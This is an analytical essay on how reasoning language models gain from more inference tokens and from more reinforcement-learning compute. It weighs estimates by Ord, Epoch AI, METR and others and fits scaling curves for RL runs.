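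Accuracy levels off at higher compute on harder questions. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) plots the accuracy of 19 open models, each writing one full chain of thought, against the FLOP used per question. On GSM8K and MATH500, two easier mathematics tests, accuracy stopped rising below 10¹⁶ FLOP, about half a minute on one H100 chip at 30% utilisation. On GPQA and the 2025 AIME, it levelled off only at much higher compute. However, each point on the plot is a different model, so the curve mixes the effects of longer chains and larger models, and its slope may not apply to any single model.

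On some tasks, more thinking lowers the score. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Edinburgh and elsewhere, demonstrates this on tasks such as counting problems with distracting details and predictions from data with misleading features. Claude models became increasingly distracted by irrelevant information as they reasoned for longer. Because the researchers designed the tasks to produce this result, the paper shows that it can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary use. Epoch AI's survey of common benchmarks is a better guide to that. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of them, including a test of identifying where someone took a photograph, and gained more than 5 points on most of the others.

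### Ord's decomposition of the first reasoning models

Reasoning models combine new training with longer answers. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tried to measure how much each contributed. He used Epoch AI's data on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumed that Anthropic had built it from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He plotted each model's accuracy against the average number of tokens in its answers and drew a trend line through the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at several thinking budgets. The older model's point lies slightly below that line.

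Call the older model's score b and its average answer length n₀, and let f(n) be the height of the trend line at length n. With n₁ as the longest chain, the total gain splits into two parts:

- gain at equal length = f(n₀) − b
- gain from longer chains = f(n₁) − f(n₀)

On MATH level 5, a set of competition problems, the first part was 6 points. The second was 28 points, for chains up to 30 times as long. A 30-fold increase is about 1.5 OOMs, so the second part was about 19 points per OOM.

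| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Epoch AI split the same gain evenly between training and inference. It attributed to training all of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement over its predecessor with extended thinking switched off. But even with extended thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the old one, and Ord attributes the benefit of those extra tokens to inference. Epoch AI also measured the gains as equivalent pretraining compute, while Ord measured them in percentage points. Ord's correction for length seems right, and it moves the split towards inference.

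Ord's percentages still depend on the order in which he adds the two changes. He adds the training first and then lengthens the chains, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet can only make good use of a chain 30 times as long because RL taught it how. OpenAI tried something like the reverse order by giving extra compute to GPT-4o, an ordinary model. A majority vote of 64 answers raised its AIME score from 9% to 13%, while a single answer from o1 scored 74%. Counted that way, nearly all of the gain would come from training. Voting is a weaker use of compute than a longer chain, so the comparison exaggerates training's share, but neither order is more correct. Ord himself describes RL as what makes the longer chains productive, and his result is best read as describing where the compute goes when someone uses the model.

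The assumption about the base model matters less. If Anthropic had also improved the base model, RL would account for even less of the gain at equal length, which favours Ord's conclusion. The straight trend line is more questionable close to 0% or 100%, but Ord reports that with S-shaped curves the gain from longer chains is still substantially larger than the gain at equal length. A more serious limit is that the evidence covers one pair of models on three tests of mathematics and science, from a time when developers had used very little RL. Ord says that comparing one generation of reasoning models with the next would be more important, but that outsiders lack the data to do it cleanly.

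### What METR's token curves add

Eli Lifland, who works on forecasts of AI progress, disagrees with Ord about how much of the recent progress came from inference. His main evidence comes from METR, which gives models software tasks and estimates each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR also plots how the horizon grows as the budget for each attempt increases. On the chart from its GPT-5 evaluation, GPT-4o levels off at around ten minutes, while GPT-5 passes two hours.

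The step from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is hard to convert into OOMs of inference using the chart, because its value depends on task length. On ten-minute tasks it is worth zero OOMs or slightly fewer, because GPT-5 appears to cost a little more there. On tasks of two hours, or even about twenty minutes, Lifland regards the improvement as practically infinite, because no achievable budget would bring GPT-4o to a 50% success rate. He cares most about the hard tasks and concludes that the large majority of recent gains did not come from inference. He also cites Anthropic's results on SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing test. Claude Opus 4.5, which came roughly two months after Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched its upper scores with about a fifth of the tokens.

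Lifland acknowledges that "infinite" is a simplification, since a model has some chance of success on a task of any length. If GPT-4o had a 1 in 100 chance of completing a two-hour task on each attempt, it would need 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, it would need about 6,900. Someone would also have to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy when the task comes with tests and difficult otherwise.

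METR later found the same flattening in a newer model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It allowed the model 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then, and measured a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes. The model used the tokens productively, but the last 0.8 OOM of inference, from 5 million to 32 million tokens, brought only modest gains. METR warns that differences in its software and in the developers' interfaces can make comparisons of absolute token use between models misleading. This weakens the claim about which model needs fewer tokens on ten-minute tasks, but matters less for the height at which each curve levels off, which Lifland's argument depends on. METR also counts every unfinished attempt as a failure, so part of the rise at small budgets comes from models having enough tokens to finish at all.

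Ord's and Lifland's results can both be true. Longer chains of thought account for most of the first reasoning models' gain because those models were far below their plateau on mathematics and science questions. GPT-4o had already reached its plateau on METR's tasks, so only a better-trained model could go further. Lifland's comparison doesn't isolate RL, though, because OpenAI changed much else between GPT-4o and GPT-5. A tenfold increase in inference therefore has no fixed value in a count of OOMs. It can add 30 points when a model is well below its plateau and close to nothing once the model reaches it, and training largely determines where the plateau begins.

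### Measurements from 2026

Newer models show the same pattern. *GIM* (2026), a paper on a benchmark that mixes several kinds of reasoning, treats each thinking level of a model as a separate test-taker and places them all on one ability scale, measured in logits (log-odds). From low to high thinking, Claude 4.6 Opus gained 0.92 logits and GPT-5.4 gained 0.62, which the paper compares to the gap between two different frontier models. In the simplest version of this scale, a gain of 0.6 to 0.9 logits raises a model's chance of solving a question from 50% to between 65% and 71%.

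The odds in the o1 chart rise fourfold per OOM, or 1.4 logits. At that rate, the gains in *GIM* would correspond to roughly 3 to 4.5 times more compute, though developers don't define low and high as fixed multiples. The gain from low to medium thinking was largest on spatial and intuitive questions (0.42 logits) and smallest on questions about constraints (0.17). GPT-5.4 Pro had nearly reached its limit at the high setting, and scored only 0.012 logits higher at extra-high, well within the measurement error. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) argues that researchers should measure the benefit of additional thinking directly, since a chain of 8,000 tokens costs 16 times as much as one of 500 and may leave the answer no better, or even worse.

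OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a no-reasoning setting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on the third version of the puzzles, where a model must explore an interactive environment and learn its rules. ARC Prize ran each setting in two harnesses, the software that passes information between the model and the environment. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compresses long conversations.

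| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The top row is the closest of these results to single-pass answering, in which a model replies without a chain of thought. In the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning, so a small amount of reasoning did not help. But Astra took many steps in each environment and could write notes between them, which can partly substitute for a chain of thought. A clean test of single-pass reasoning would use questions that take one reply and allow the model to write only the answer. Switching off a reasoning setting doesn't guarantee that the model writes only the answer, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's longer answers with extended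 thinking off show.

The choice of harness had a large effect too. Moving from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter harness added 36 points at maximum reasoning and about 80 at low, whereas going from low to maximum reasoning within the Standard harness added 45. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published a few weeks earlier, describes how keeping the reasoning between steps and compressing the conversation tripled the score of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra also suggest that the harness has a large effect.

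The reasoning setting is also a poor measure of compute for an agent. In both harnesses, the run at maximum reasoning was the cheapest of the six, and in the Standard harness it cost about half as much as the run with no reasoning. Astra probably needed fewer steps when it thought longer before each one.

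## How much compute goes into reinforcement learning, and how long can it outgrow the rest?

The RL that trains models to use long chains of thought took very little compute at first, so developers could increase it quickly. For the best-documented early model, RL took about 5% as much chip time as pretraining. By mid-2025, at least one large developer seems to have used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Once RL uses that much, its compute can grow only about as fast as the developer's total compute.

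### How RL uses compute

In each step of RL, the model writes several attempts at each of several problems, software or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the better ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, describes using 32 problems per step, 16 attempts at each and up to 32,768 tokens per attempt, so a single step can generate nearly 17 million tokens.

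*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) extends the shortcut formula for pretraining, 6 × parameters × tokens, to RL. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six. Some methods also run each attempt through an older copy of the model, so that the new one doesn't drift too far from it, and this takes two more:

RL compute = 8 × parameters × tokens generated (10 × with the older copy)

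By this formula, a token takes 1.3 to 1.7 times as many operations in RL as in pretraining. The ratio is even higher in chip time, because chips run further below their peak speed when they generate text. Epoch AI assumes they reach 5 to 20% of peak during RL and 15 to 35% during pretraining. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a paper on two small models for Cantonese, generating attempts took 81% of the time in a typical step for one model and 87% for the other. The larger model's attempts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the time.

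If RL and pretraining run on the same chips for the same amount of time, RL may perform only about half as many operations. Estimates of RL's share of compute therefore depend on whether they count operations or chip-hours.

### Estimates for the models of 2025

Epoch AI first estimated that DeepSeek generated about 2 trillion tokens during R1's RL stage. R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the formula gives 8 × 37 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹² ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure. That was about 20% of the compute DeepSeek used to pretrain the base model, V3, and would have cost about $1 million.

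DeepSeek later published much lower numbers. It used 101,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 to train R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, and 41,000 to train R1. Creating examples for fine-tuning took another 5,000. At $2 an hour, the total is $294,000. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, that figure first appeared in the supplement to the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Epoch AI calculates that pretraining V3 took 2.66 million H800 hours, so the two RL runs used about 5% as many.

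The chip-hours also limit how many operations DeepSeek can have performed. An H800 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision, which gives

142,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 5 × 10²³ FLOP at full speed.

At 5 to 20% of peak speed, the runs would have used 2.5 × 10²² to 10²³ FLOP. Using 8-bit arithmetic would double that to between 5 × 10²² and 2 × 10²³, so the outside estimate of 6 × 10²³ was probably at least three times too high.

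Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia used about 10²³ FLOP of RL compute for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, less than 1% of what Meta had used to pretrain the underlying Llama model. Nvidia reported 140,000 hours on H100 chips, almost the same as DeepSeek's total on chips of about the same speed, and Epoch AI assumed they ran at 30% of peak speed. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch AI multiplied 90 steps by 64 problems, 8 attempts per problem and a guessed 10,000 tokens per attempt to get 460 million tokens, or less than 10²⁰ FLOP. Both models had also learned from the outputs of other reasoning models, so their developers may have needed less RL than DeepSeek did.

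Leading American developers have only hinted at their RL compute. In January 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that "spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains" and that companies were working to spend hundreds of millions and then billions. Epoch AI couldn't tell whether he had particular models in mind, but R1's $294,000 falls between his two figures. OpenAI's chart showed o3 using ten times o1's RL compute. If o1 used about 10²³ FLOP, as R1 probably did, o3 used about 10²⁴. Epoch AI suspects o1 was a larger model than R1, which would make its RL take more compute.

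The largest claim came from xAI in July 2025. According to Ord, a chart in the launch video for Grok 4 suggests that its RL used as much compute as its pretraining. If xAI used about as much compute to pretrain Grok 4 as Grok 3, the RL would have taken around 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, thousands of times more than R1's. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity between RL and pretraining compute but were probably close.

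| Model | Evidence | RL compute | Relative to pretraining of the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Estimated tokens | under 10²⁰ FLOP | under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Reported chip-hours | about 10²³ FLOP | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, first estimate | Estimated tokens | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1, after disclosure | Reported chip-hours | 0.25–1 × 10²³ FLOP at 16-bit | about 5% of chip time |
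| Grok 4 | Company's chart | no figure | about 100% |

### Disclosures from 2026

Published figures from 2026 come mostly from smaller developers, who usually start with someone else's base model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, lists 763 GPU-hours for the RL run behind the released model, about 35,000 for continued pretraining (training an existing model on more text), and about 17,000 for fine-tuning on worked examples. *CantoneseLLM v2* lists 1,697 GPU-hours for RL and 327 for all other stages combined. RL thus used about 2% as many GPU-hours as continued pretraining in the first project and about five times as many as all other stages in the second. Neither comparison includes the original pretraining, so these ratios can't be compared with the ones for R1 or Grok 4.

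Cursor, which makes software for programmers, says in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it scaled RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model it had used for Composer 1, and that post-training then took more compute than pretraining the base model had. *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85% of that later model's compute to "additional training and RL" on top of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot. If the other 15% is Moonshot's original training, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as Moonshot did.

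That share includes more than RL. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush says Cursor built Composer 2 by continuing to pretrain the same Kimi checkpoint on code before RL. He also reports that models that got better at predicting text during this pretraining did better after RL, which gives developers a reason to keep funding both.

Cursor's figures show that RL compute can far exceed the compute used to pretrain one particular model. They are weak evidence about the largest developers, whose base models may have taken many times more compute to pretrain. Kourabi and Patel (2026), chip industry analysts, wrote in January that the labs were "laser focused" on scaling compute for RL, which fits the trend but doesn't quantify it.

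### Why the first scale-ups were cheap

Suppose RL uses r times as much compute as pretraining. If a developer multiplies RL compute by 10 and leaves pretraining alone, total training compute grows by a factor of

(1 + 10r) ÷ (1 + r).

The cost of the same tenfold increase therefore depends almost entirely on where RL starts.

| RL before the increase, relative to pretraining | RL after | Growth in total training compute |
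|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09x |
| 5% | 50% | 1.43x |
| 10% | 100% | 1.82x |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5x |
| 1,000% | 10,000% | 9.2x |

Ord uses the top row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. A developer in that position can increase RL compute by a full OOM while increasing total compute by only about 0.04 OOM. He places Grok 4 in the fourth row. Composer 1.5 shows how quickly a developer can move down the table. It used 20 times as much RL compute as Composer 1. If nearly all of its post-training compute was RL, and that compute only just exceeded pretraining, then RL for Composer 1 was about 5% of pretraining. The 20-fold increase in RL therefore raised total compute by a factor of only 1.9, but another 20-fold increase would raise it by a factor of 10.5.

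Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had already scaled RL roughly a millionfold, or six OOMs, while at most doubling the total cost of training. OpenAI's chart covers four of those OOMs, from the earliest version of o1 to o3. Ord infers about one more for GPT-5 from the reduction in tokens it needed to match o3's scores, and he doesn't account for the sixth separately. The multiple is large partly because the count starts from an early version of o1 that had received almost no RL. His cost estimate doesn't depend on that starting point, because total compute at most doubles as long as RL uses no more than pretraining.

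A second millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would be unaffordable. If reinforcement learning starts with as much compute as the rest of training, the formula gives a total about 500,000 times larger, which Ord rounds to a million. He calculates that for Grok 4, this would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five new data centres of the same size, then running them on five years' worth of the world's electricity.

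However, RL compute may still have room to grow another tenfold. If a base model needed 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, and its RL took the same amount, ten times more RL would bring the total to 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than Grok-3 used. A few companies could pay for that, but they would give up the advantage that had let OpenAI train a smaller model than GPT-4.5. Ord likewise expected that developers might manage another tenfold increase after GPT-5, and that it would be the last cheap one.

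### When RL catches up with total compute

In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long the rapid growth could last. By its count, OpenAI had released o3 just four months after o1, with ten times the RL compute. A pace of 10x every four months is 3 OOMs a year, while the training compute of the largest models was growing about 4x a year, or 0.6 OOM. If RL starts G OOMs below the largest training runs, it catches up after

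years = G ÷ (3 − 0.6).

Epoch AI put the largest training runs at just over 10²⁶ FLOP and thought RL compute might be less than three orders of magnitude behind. It considered growth rates for RL compute of 10x every three to five months.

| RL's distance below the largest runs | 10x every 3 months | 10x every 4 months | 10x every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 4 months | 5 months | 7 months |
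| 2 OOMs | 7 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| 3 OOMs | 11 months | 15 months | 20 months |

Epoch AI estimated R1 at 2.2 OOMs below 10²⁶ and concluded that the gap would close by 2026. DeepSeek's later disclosure puts R1 about 3 OOMs below, but RL compute is growing so fast that this several-fold difference delays that by only about four months at the middle pace.

Once RL compute catches up with the rest of training compute, it can grow no faster than total compute. At 4x a year, an OOM takes 20 months instead of four. Epoch AI expected that progress in reasoning models might slow as well. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic claimed in early 2025 that they couldn't sustain their rate of RL scaling for more than one to two years.

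The arithmetic is sound, since reinforcement learning compute can't keep growing faster than the total it is part of. The argument's weakness was assuming that developers would keep up a pace observed only once, between o1 and o3. The Grok 4 chart suggests that xAI reached the limit faster than Epoch AI expected. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have disclosed nothing comparable that shows whether or when they reached it.

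The ceiling could also rise faster than it has in the past. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4x a year since 2010, and developers can temporarily exceed that rate by buying a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five largest developers together probably used less than half. But even using every chip in the world would give OpenAI a one-time gain of at most one OOM. Epoch AI also reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, or one OOM every two and a half years.

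### Tasks, experiments and transfer

RL needs suitable problems as well as chips. In a method that compares attempts at the same problem, the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, so a developer has to keep finding problems of the right difficulty. In DeepSeek's tests, R1-Zero soon reached 90 to 95% on the easier levels of a mathematics benchmark and stayed there, while its score on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. Epoch AI warned that it might be hard to find, write or generate enough suitable problems to keep scaling.

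Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that tasks must be easy to check and also "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel in identical copies of a simulated setting. Code meets this condition because a thousand agents can each work on their own copy of a program. Online shopping doesn't, because a retailer would detect and block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. Developers can build imitations of common websites and applications, but this takes a lot of labour. The essay partly attributes models' slow progress at using computers to this difficulty. It also mentions that pretraining includes less high-quality visual data and that video fills models' memory faster, so comparing computer use with code can't isolate the effect of missing simulated environments.

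Developers are working on the shortage. Cursor uses earlier versions of its models to set up and check training environments, and it uses customers' interactions as another source of feedback. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which supplies training data to DeepMind, Meta and Apple, now works mostly on RL. People still do much of this work, and they may not be able to do it ten times faster each time a developer has ten times more compute.

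Experiments use compute beyond the final run. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, failed attempts raised RL compute from 1,697 GPU-hours to 2,472, or by 46%, even at a very small scale. DeepSeek's $294,000 figure excludes its earlier tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, which used other chips. If experiments and the final run together took four times as much compute as the final RL run alone, and pretraining needed no extra compute for experiments, the largest possible RL run would be 0.6 OOM smaller. With RL compute growing 10x every four months, a developer would reach the limit three months sooner. Epoch AI expects experiments to use less compute relative to the main run as methods mature, but has no data on how much they use.

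How far RL can usefully grow also depends on whether skills learned on one kind of task carry over to others. DeepSeek's comparison of R1 with V3 gives some early evidence.

| Benchmark | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, percentile among human entrants) | 58.7 | 96.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
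| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 83.3% |

R1's gains were largest in mathematics and contest programming and much smaller in ordinary software engineering, although contest programming also involves writing code. DeepSeek attributed the smaller gains to having very little RL data for engineering and expected the next version to improve. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek also fine-tuned R1 on other data, but it suggests that transfer to software engineering was weak at this scale.

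Optimists expect transfer to strengthen when developers train on millions of tasks across thousands of environments, because the model would then learn general skills such as recovering from mistakes. If they are wrong, RL has to cover each area separately. A developer that expands from one area to ten would then need ten times as much RL compute to give each area as much as the first one had.

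## How much does ten times more reinforcement-learning compute buy?

In October 2025, Ord estimated that ten times more RL compute improves a reasoning model about as much as letting it write three times as many tokens. He based this on a few charts OpenAI published when it launched o1, o3 and GPT-5, and outsiders have little other data on models of that size. Controlled experiments on smaller models have since found that the gain varies greatly with the training method, the base model and the tasks.

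### The slopes of the two o1 charts

OpenAI's o1 announcement plotted AIME accuracy against RL compute in a chart beside the one for inference. Ord read it as showing accuracy rising from about 33% to 66% over the same 2 OOMs.

| | RL chart | Inference chart |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over 100x more compute | 33% to 66% | 20% to 80% |
| Points per OOM | 16.5 | 30 |
| Odds multiplied per OOM by | 2 | 4 |
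| Compute needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 10,000x | about 100x |

The 10,000x figure is an extrapolation, because the RL chart covers only a 100x range. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of a right answer by 16. If the odds double with each OOM of RL, that takes four doublings, or 4 OOMs. If accuracy instead kept rising by 16.5 points per OOM, the 60-point gain would take 3.6 OOMs, or about 4,300x. Either way, RL needs nearly twice as many OOMs as inference for the same gain.

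By the same ratio, one OOM of RL compute is worth about half an OOM of inference compute. Since 10^0.5 is about 3.2, ten times as much RL compute should help about as much as using three times as many tokens at inference.

### Checks against o3 and GPT-5

A chart from the launch of o3 covers a longer range. On another version of AIME, accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows by 4 OOMs, or 15.5 points per OOM. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take between 4,000x and 8,000x as much compute, depending on whether one extrapolates the odds or the points. Ord regards this as some confirmation of his rule of thumb, and the figures are close enough to support that. However, the first three OOMs are o1's training, so only the last one shows that the trend continued beyond o1.

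Ord's next check uses answer length. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much RL compute as o1, so by his rule o3 should match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. OpenAI's chart of the two models' scores at different token counts shows almost exactly that. This is the most convincing of the checks because Ord predicted the number from one kind of chart and found it in another. But OpenAI may also have improved its base model or training methods between o1 and o3, in which case RL compute would explain only part of the threefold reduction in tokens.

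GPT-5 also needs about a third as many tokens as o3 to reach the same scores on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. This is a much weaker check, since OpenAI has not disclosed how much RL compute GPT-5 used, and Ord inferred a tenfold increase from the token counts. An OOM of RL was worth a full OOM of inference if OpenAI used only three times as much RL compute as for o3, but only a quarter of an OOM if it used 100 times as much.

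Ord could not repeat the checks for other companies because they keep their training curves confidential. He argued that none of them can be getting notably better returns, because their models are roughly on par with OpenAI's. But similar performance doesn't imply similar returns, since a company with better returns could have reached the same level with less RL compute.

### What the charts leave open

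*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a later version of Ord's essay, includes a copy of the o1 charts with relative compute marked, which confirms that each axis covers 100x. The absolute amounts of compute are still unknown.

The charts also have few data points, and Ord extrapolated from them, so small errors matter. If the true values on the RL chart were 30% and 70% instead of 33% and 66%, going from 20% to 80% would take about 1,900x. If they were 36% and 62%, it would take about 160,000x. Errors of three or four points are plausible on an exam with 15 questions. The same errors on the o3 chart give a narrower range, from about 1,100x to 22,000x. The 10,000x figure is therefore accurate to about an OOM. All of these values are well above 100x, so the conclusion that RL had the shallower slope on this exam is more secure than the 10,000x figure.

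AIME is also a single test, and it covers mathematics, the subject where RL has helped most. DeepSeek's R1, for instance, improved much less on software engineering. Applying a slope from mathematics to other work requires knowing how much RL the developer devoted to that work.

The length of o1's answers at each point on the RL chart is also unclear. Answers often get longer during RL. If they doubled in length with each OOM of RL compute, the extra 0.3 OOM of inference would add about 9 points at 30 points per OOM, which is more than half of the 16.5 points. If OpenAI instead held the length fixed, the chart leaves out the longer chains of thought that Ord considers the main benefit of RL. The chart could therefore overstate or understate the gain from RL compute. The comparison of o1 with o3 avoids this problem because it measures how many tokens each model needs for a given score.

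### The information argument

Ord also gave a reason to expect RL to be inefficient. In pretraining, the model gets a correction on every token it predicts. In RL, it may write 10,000 tokens before a checker marks the answer right or wrong. That verdict carries at most one bit of information, and less when the outcome is predictable. If the model succeeds on 10% of its attempts, a verdict carries about 0.47 bits on average, and if it succeeds on 1%, about 0.08.

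If each token of pretraining text carries just one bit, then 10,000 tokens of pretraining provide at least 10,000 times as much information as an RL attempt of the same length, which yields at most one bit. For attempts of a thousand to a million tokens, the ratio would be 1,000 to 1,000,000, the same range as in Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

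This helps explain why RL might need so much compute, but not why its slope would be shallow. If RL needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for every gain, its curve would sit 4 OOMs further to the right on a logarithmic chart but be just as steep. The slope becomes shallower only if each FLOP provides less and less information as training continues. That could happen if attempts keep getting longer. Suppose their length grows in proportion to n, the number of attempts so far. Total compute then grows as n², while the number of verdicts grows only as n, so an OOM of compute brings half an OOM of information. But developers limit the length of attempts, so this can't go on for long.

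Counting bits also ignores how useful each bit is. Most of what a model learns from predicting web text has nothing to do with solving mathematics problems, whereas every RL verdict concerns the skill the developer wants. R1's RL runs took about 5% as much chip time as pretraining. At a ten-thousandth of the information per FLOP, they would have supplied at most a 200,000th as much information in total. R1 still scored twice as high as its base model on AIME, so the amount of information is a poor guide to the size of the gain.

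### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's newsletter post *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) responds to Ord. It agrees that when a model can solve a task by computing for longer, adding inference often seems more efficient than adding RL. But RL also makes new tasks possible, including many of METR's, and for these, as Lifland had argued, no increase in inference could replace it. Solving these tasks still usually takes long answers, so RL and inference have to grow together.

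The main disagreement is over the 10,000x, which the post advises treating "with a grain of salt" because the axis numbers are missing, there are few data points, and better methods could improve the slope. In one published comparison, a newer RL recipe had more than twice the slope of an older one. If OpenAI's slope doubled, going from 20% to 80% would take 100x more RL compute instead of 10,000x, the same multiple as for inference. The post argues that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it trained o1 and o3, because RL was a small share of the total cost. It adds that better and more varied training tasks have probably improved the slope since then.

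The post also notes that much of the effort since o3 has gone into subjects other than mathematics and coding. Compute used to teach a model office work may add nothing to its AIME score, so the AIME curve would understate the total return. This is a fair objection to using one exam, but it doesn't show that the return within each subject has risen, and the post gives no measurement from a leading model for any of these improvements.

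### Fitted curves from 400,000 GPU-hours

The comparison of recipes comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a project by researchers at Meta and several universities. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they measured how often the model solved 1,000 similar held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. Runs to compare individual methods used about 4,000 GPU-hours. The team then combined the best methods into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested variants of it for 16,000 GPU-hours. Its longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, but on newer chips.

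They described each run with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the run approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the success rate rises.

Researchers usually fit pretraining with a power law, which approaches its limit without the slow start of an S-curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, leaving out the earliest part, and it predicted a ceiling of 100%. The run levelled off near 65%. The S-curve predicted 64.5% from the same data and closely matched the second half of the run. For a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, they fitted the S-curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted performance up to 45,000.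 The two extrapolations cover only 0.3 and 0.45 orders of magnitude of compute.

The table gives the fitted values for several runs. The last two columns give the share of its total gain that each run would have made by a given point, according to the formula.

| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A | Gain made by 10,000 GPU-hours | Gain made by 100,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, standard ScaleRL | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% | 93% | 99.9% |
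| 8B model, longer attempts | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% | 44% | 98% |
| 8B model, larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% | 46% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% | 80% | 99% |
| 8B model, code problems in a mixed run | 1,675 | 1.09 | 61.5% | 88% | 99% |

The gain from an OOM of compute depends on where it falls on these curves. In the larger-batch run, which lasted 100,000 GPU-hours, the OOM from 10,000 to 100,000 produced about half of the total gain. Under the formula, the next OOM would add less than 1.5 percentage points.

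Further progress then requires raising the ceiling. Longer attempts and larger batches each raised it by about 3.5 points, though both made the model learn more slowly at first. Using a larger model raised it by 10 points, and that model overtook the 8B model with a sixth of the RL compute. Khatri and colleagues estimate that a fitted ceiling is uncertain by about 2 points, so these differences are real, but the smaller ones are imprecise.

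OpenAI's curve, on which the odds double with every OOM, corresponds to a B of about 0.3 and no ceiling below 100%, whereas B in the table is between 1.1 and 1.9. The small models improved quickly and reached their ceilings within an OOM or two, while OpenAI's kept improving slowly over four. One likely reason is that Khatri and colleagues increased compute by training repeatedly on the same problems. OpenAI may have had a larger and more varied set, though it has not said. But reuse alone may not explain the ceiling. *Learning from Less* (2026), a paper on RL with little data, cites an earlier study in which using each mathematics problem up to 25 times worked almost as well as using new ones.

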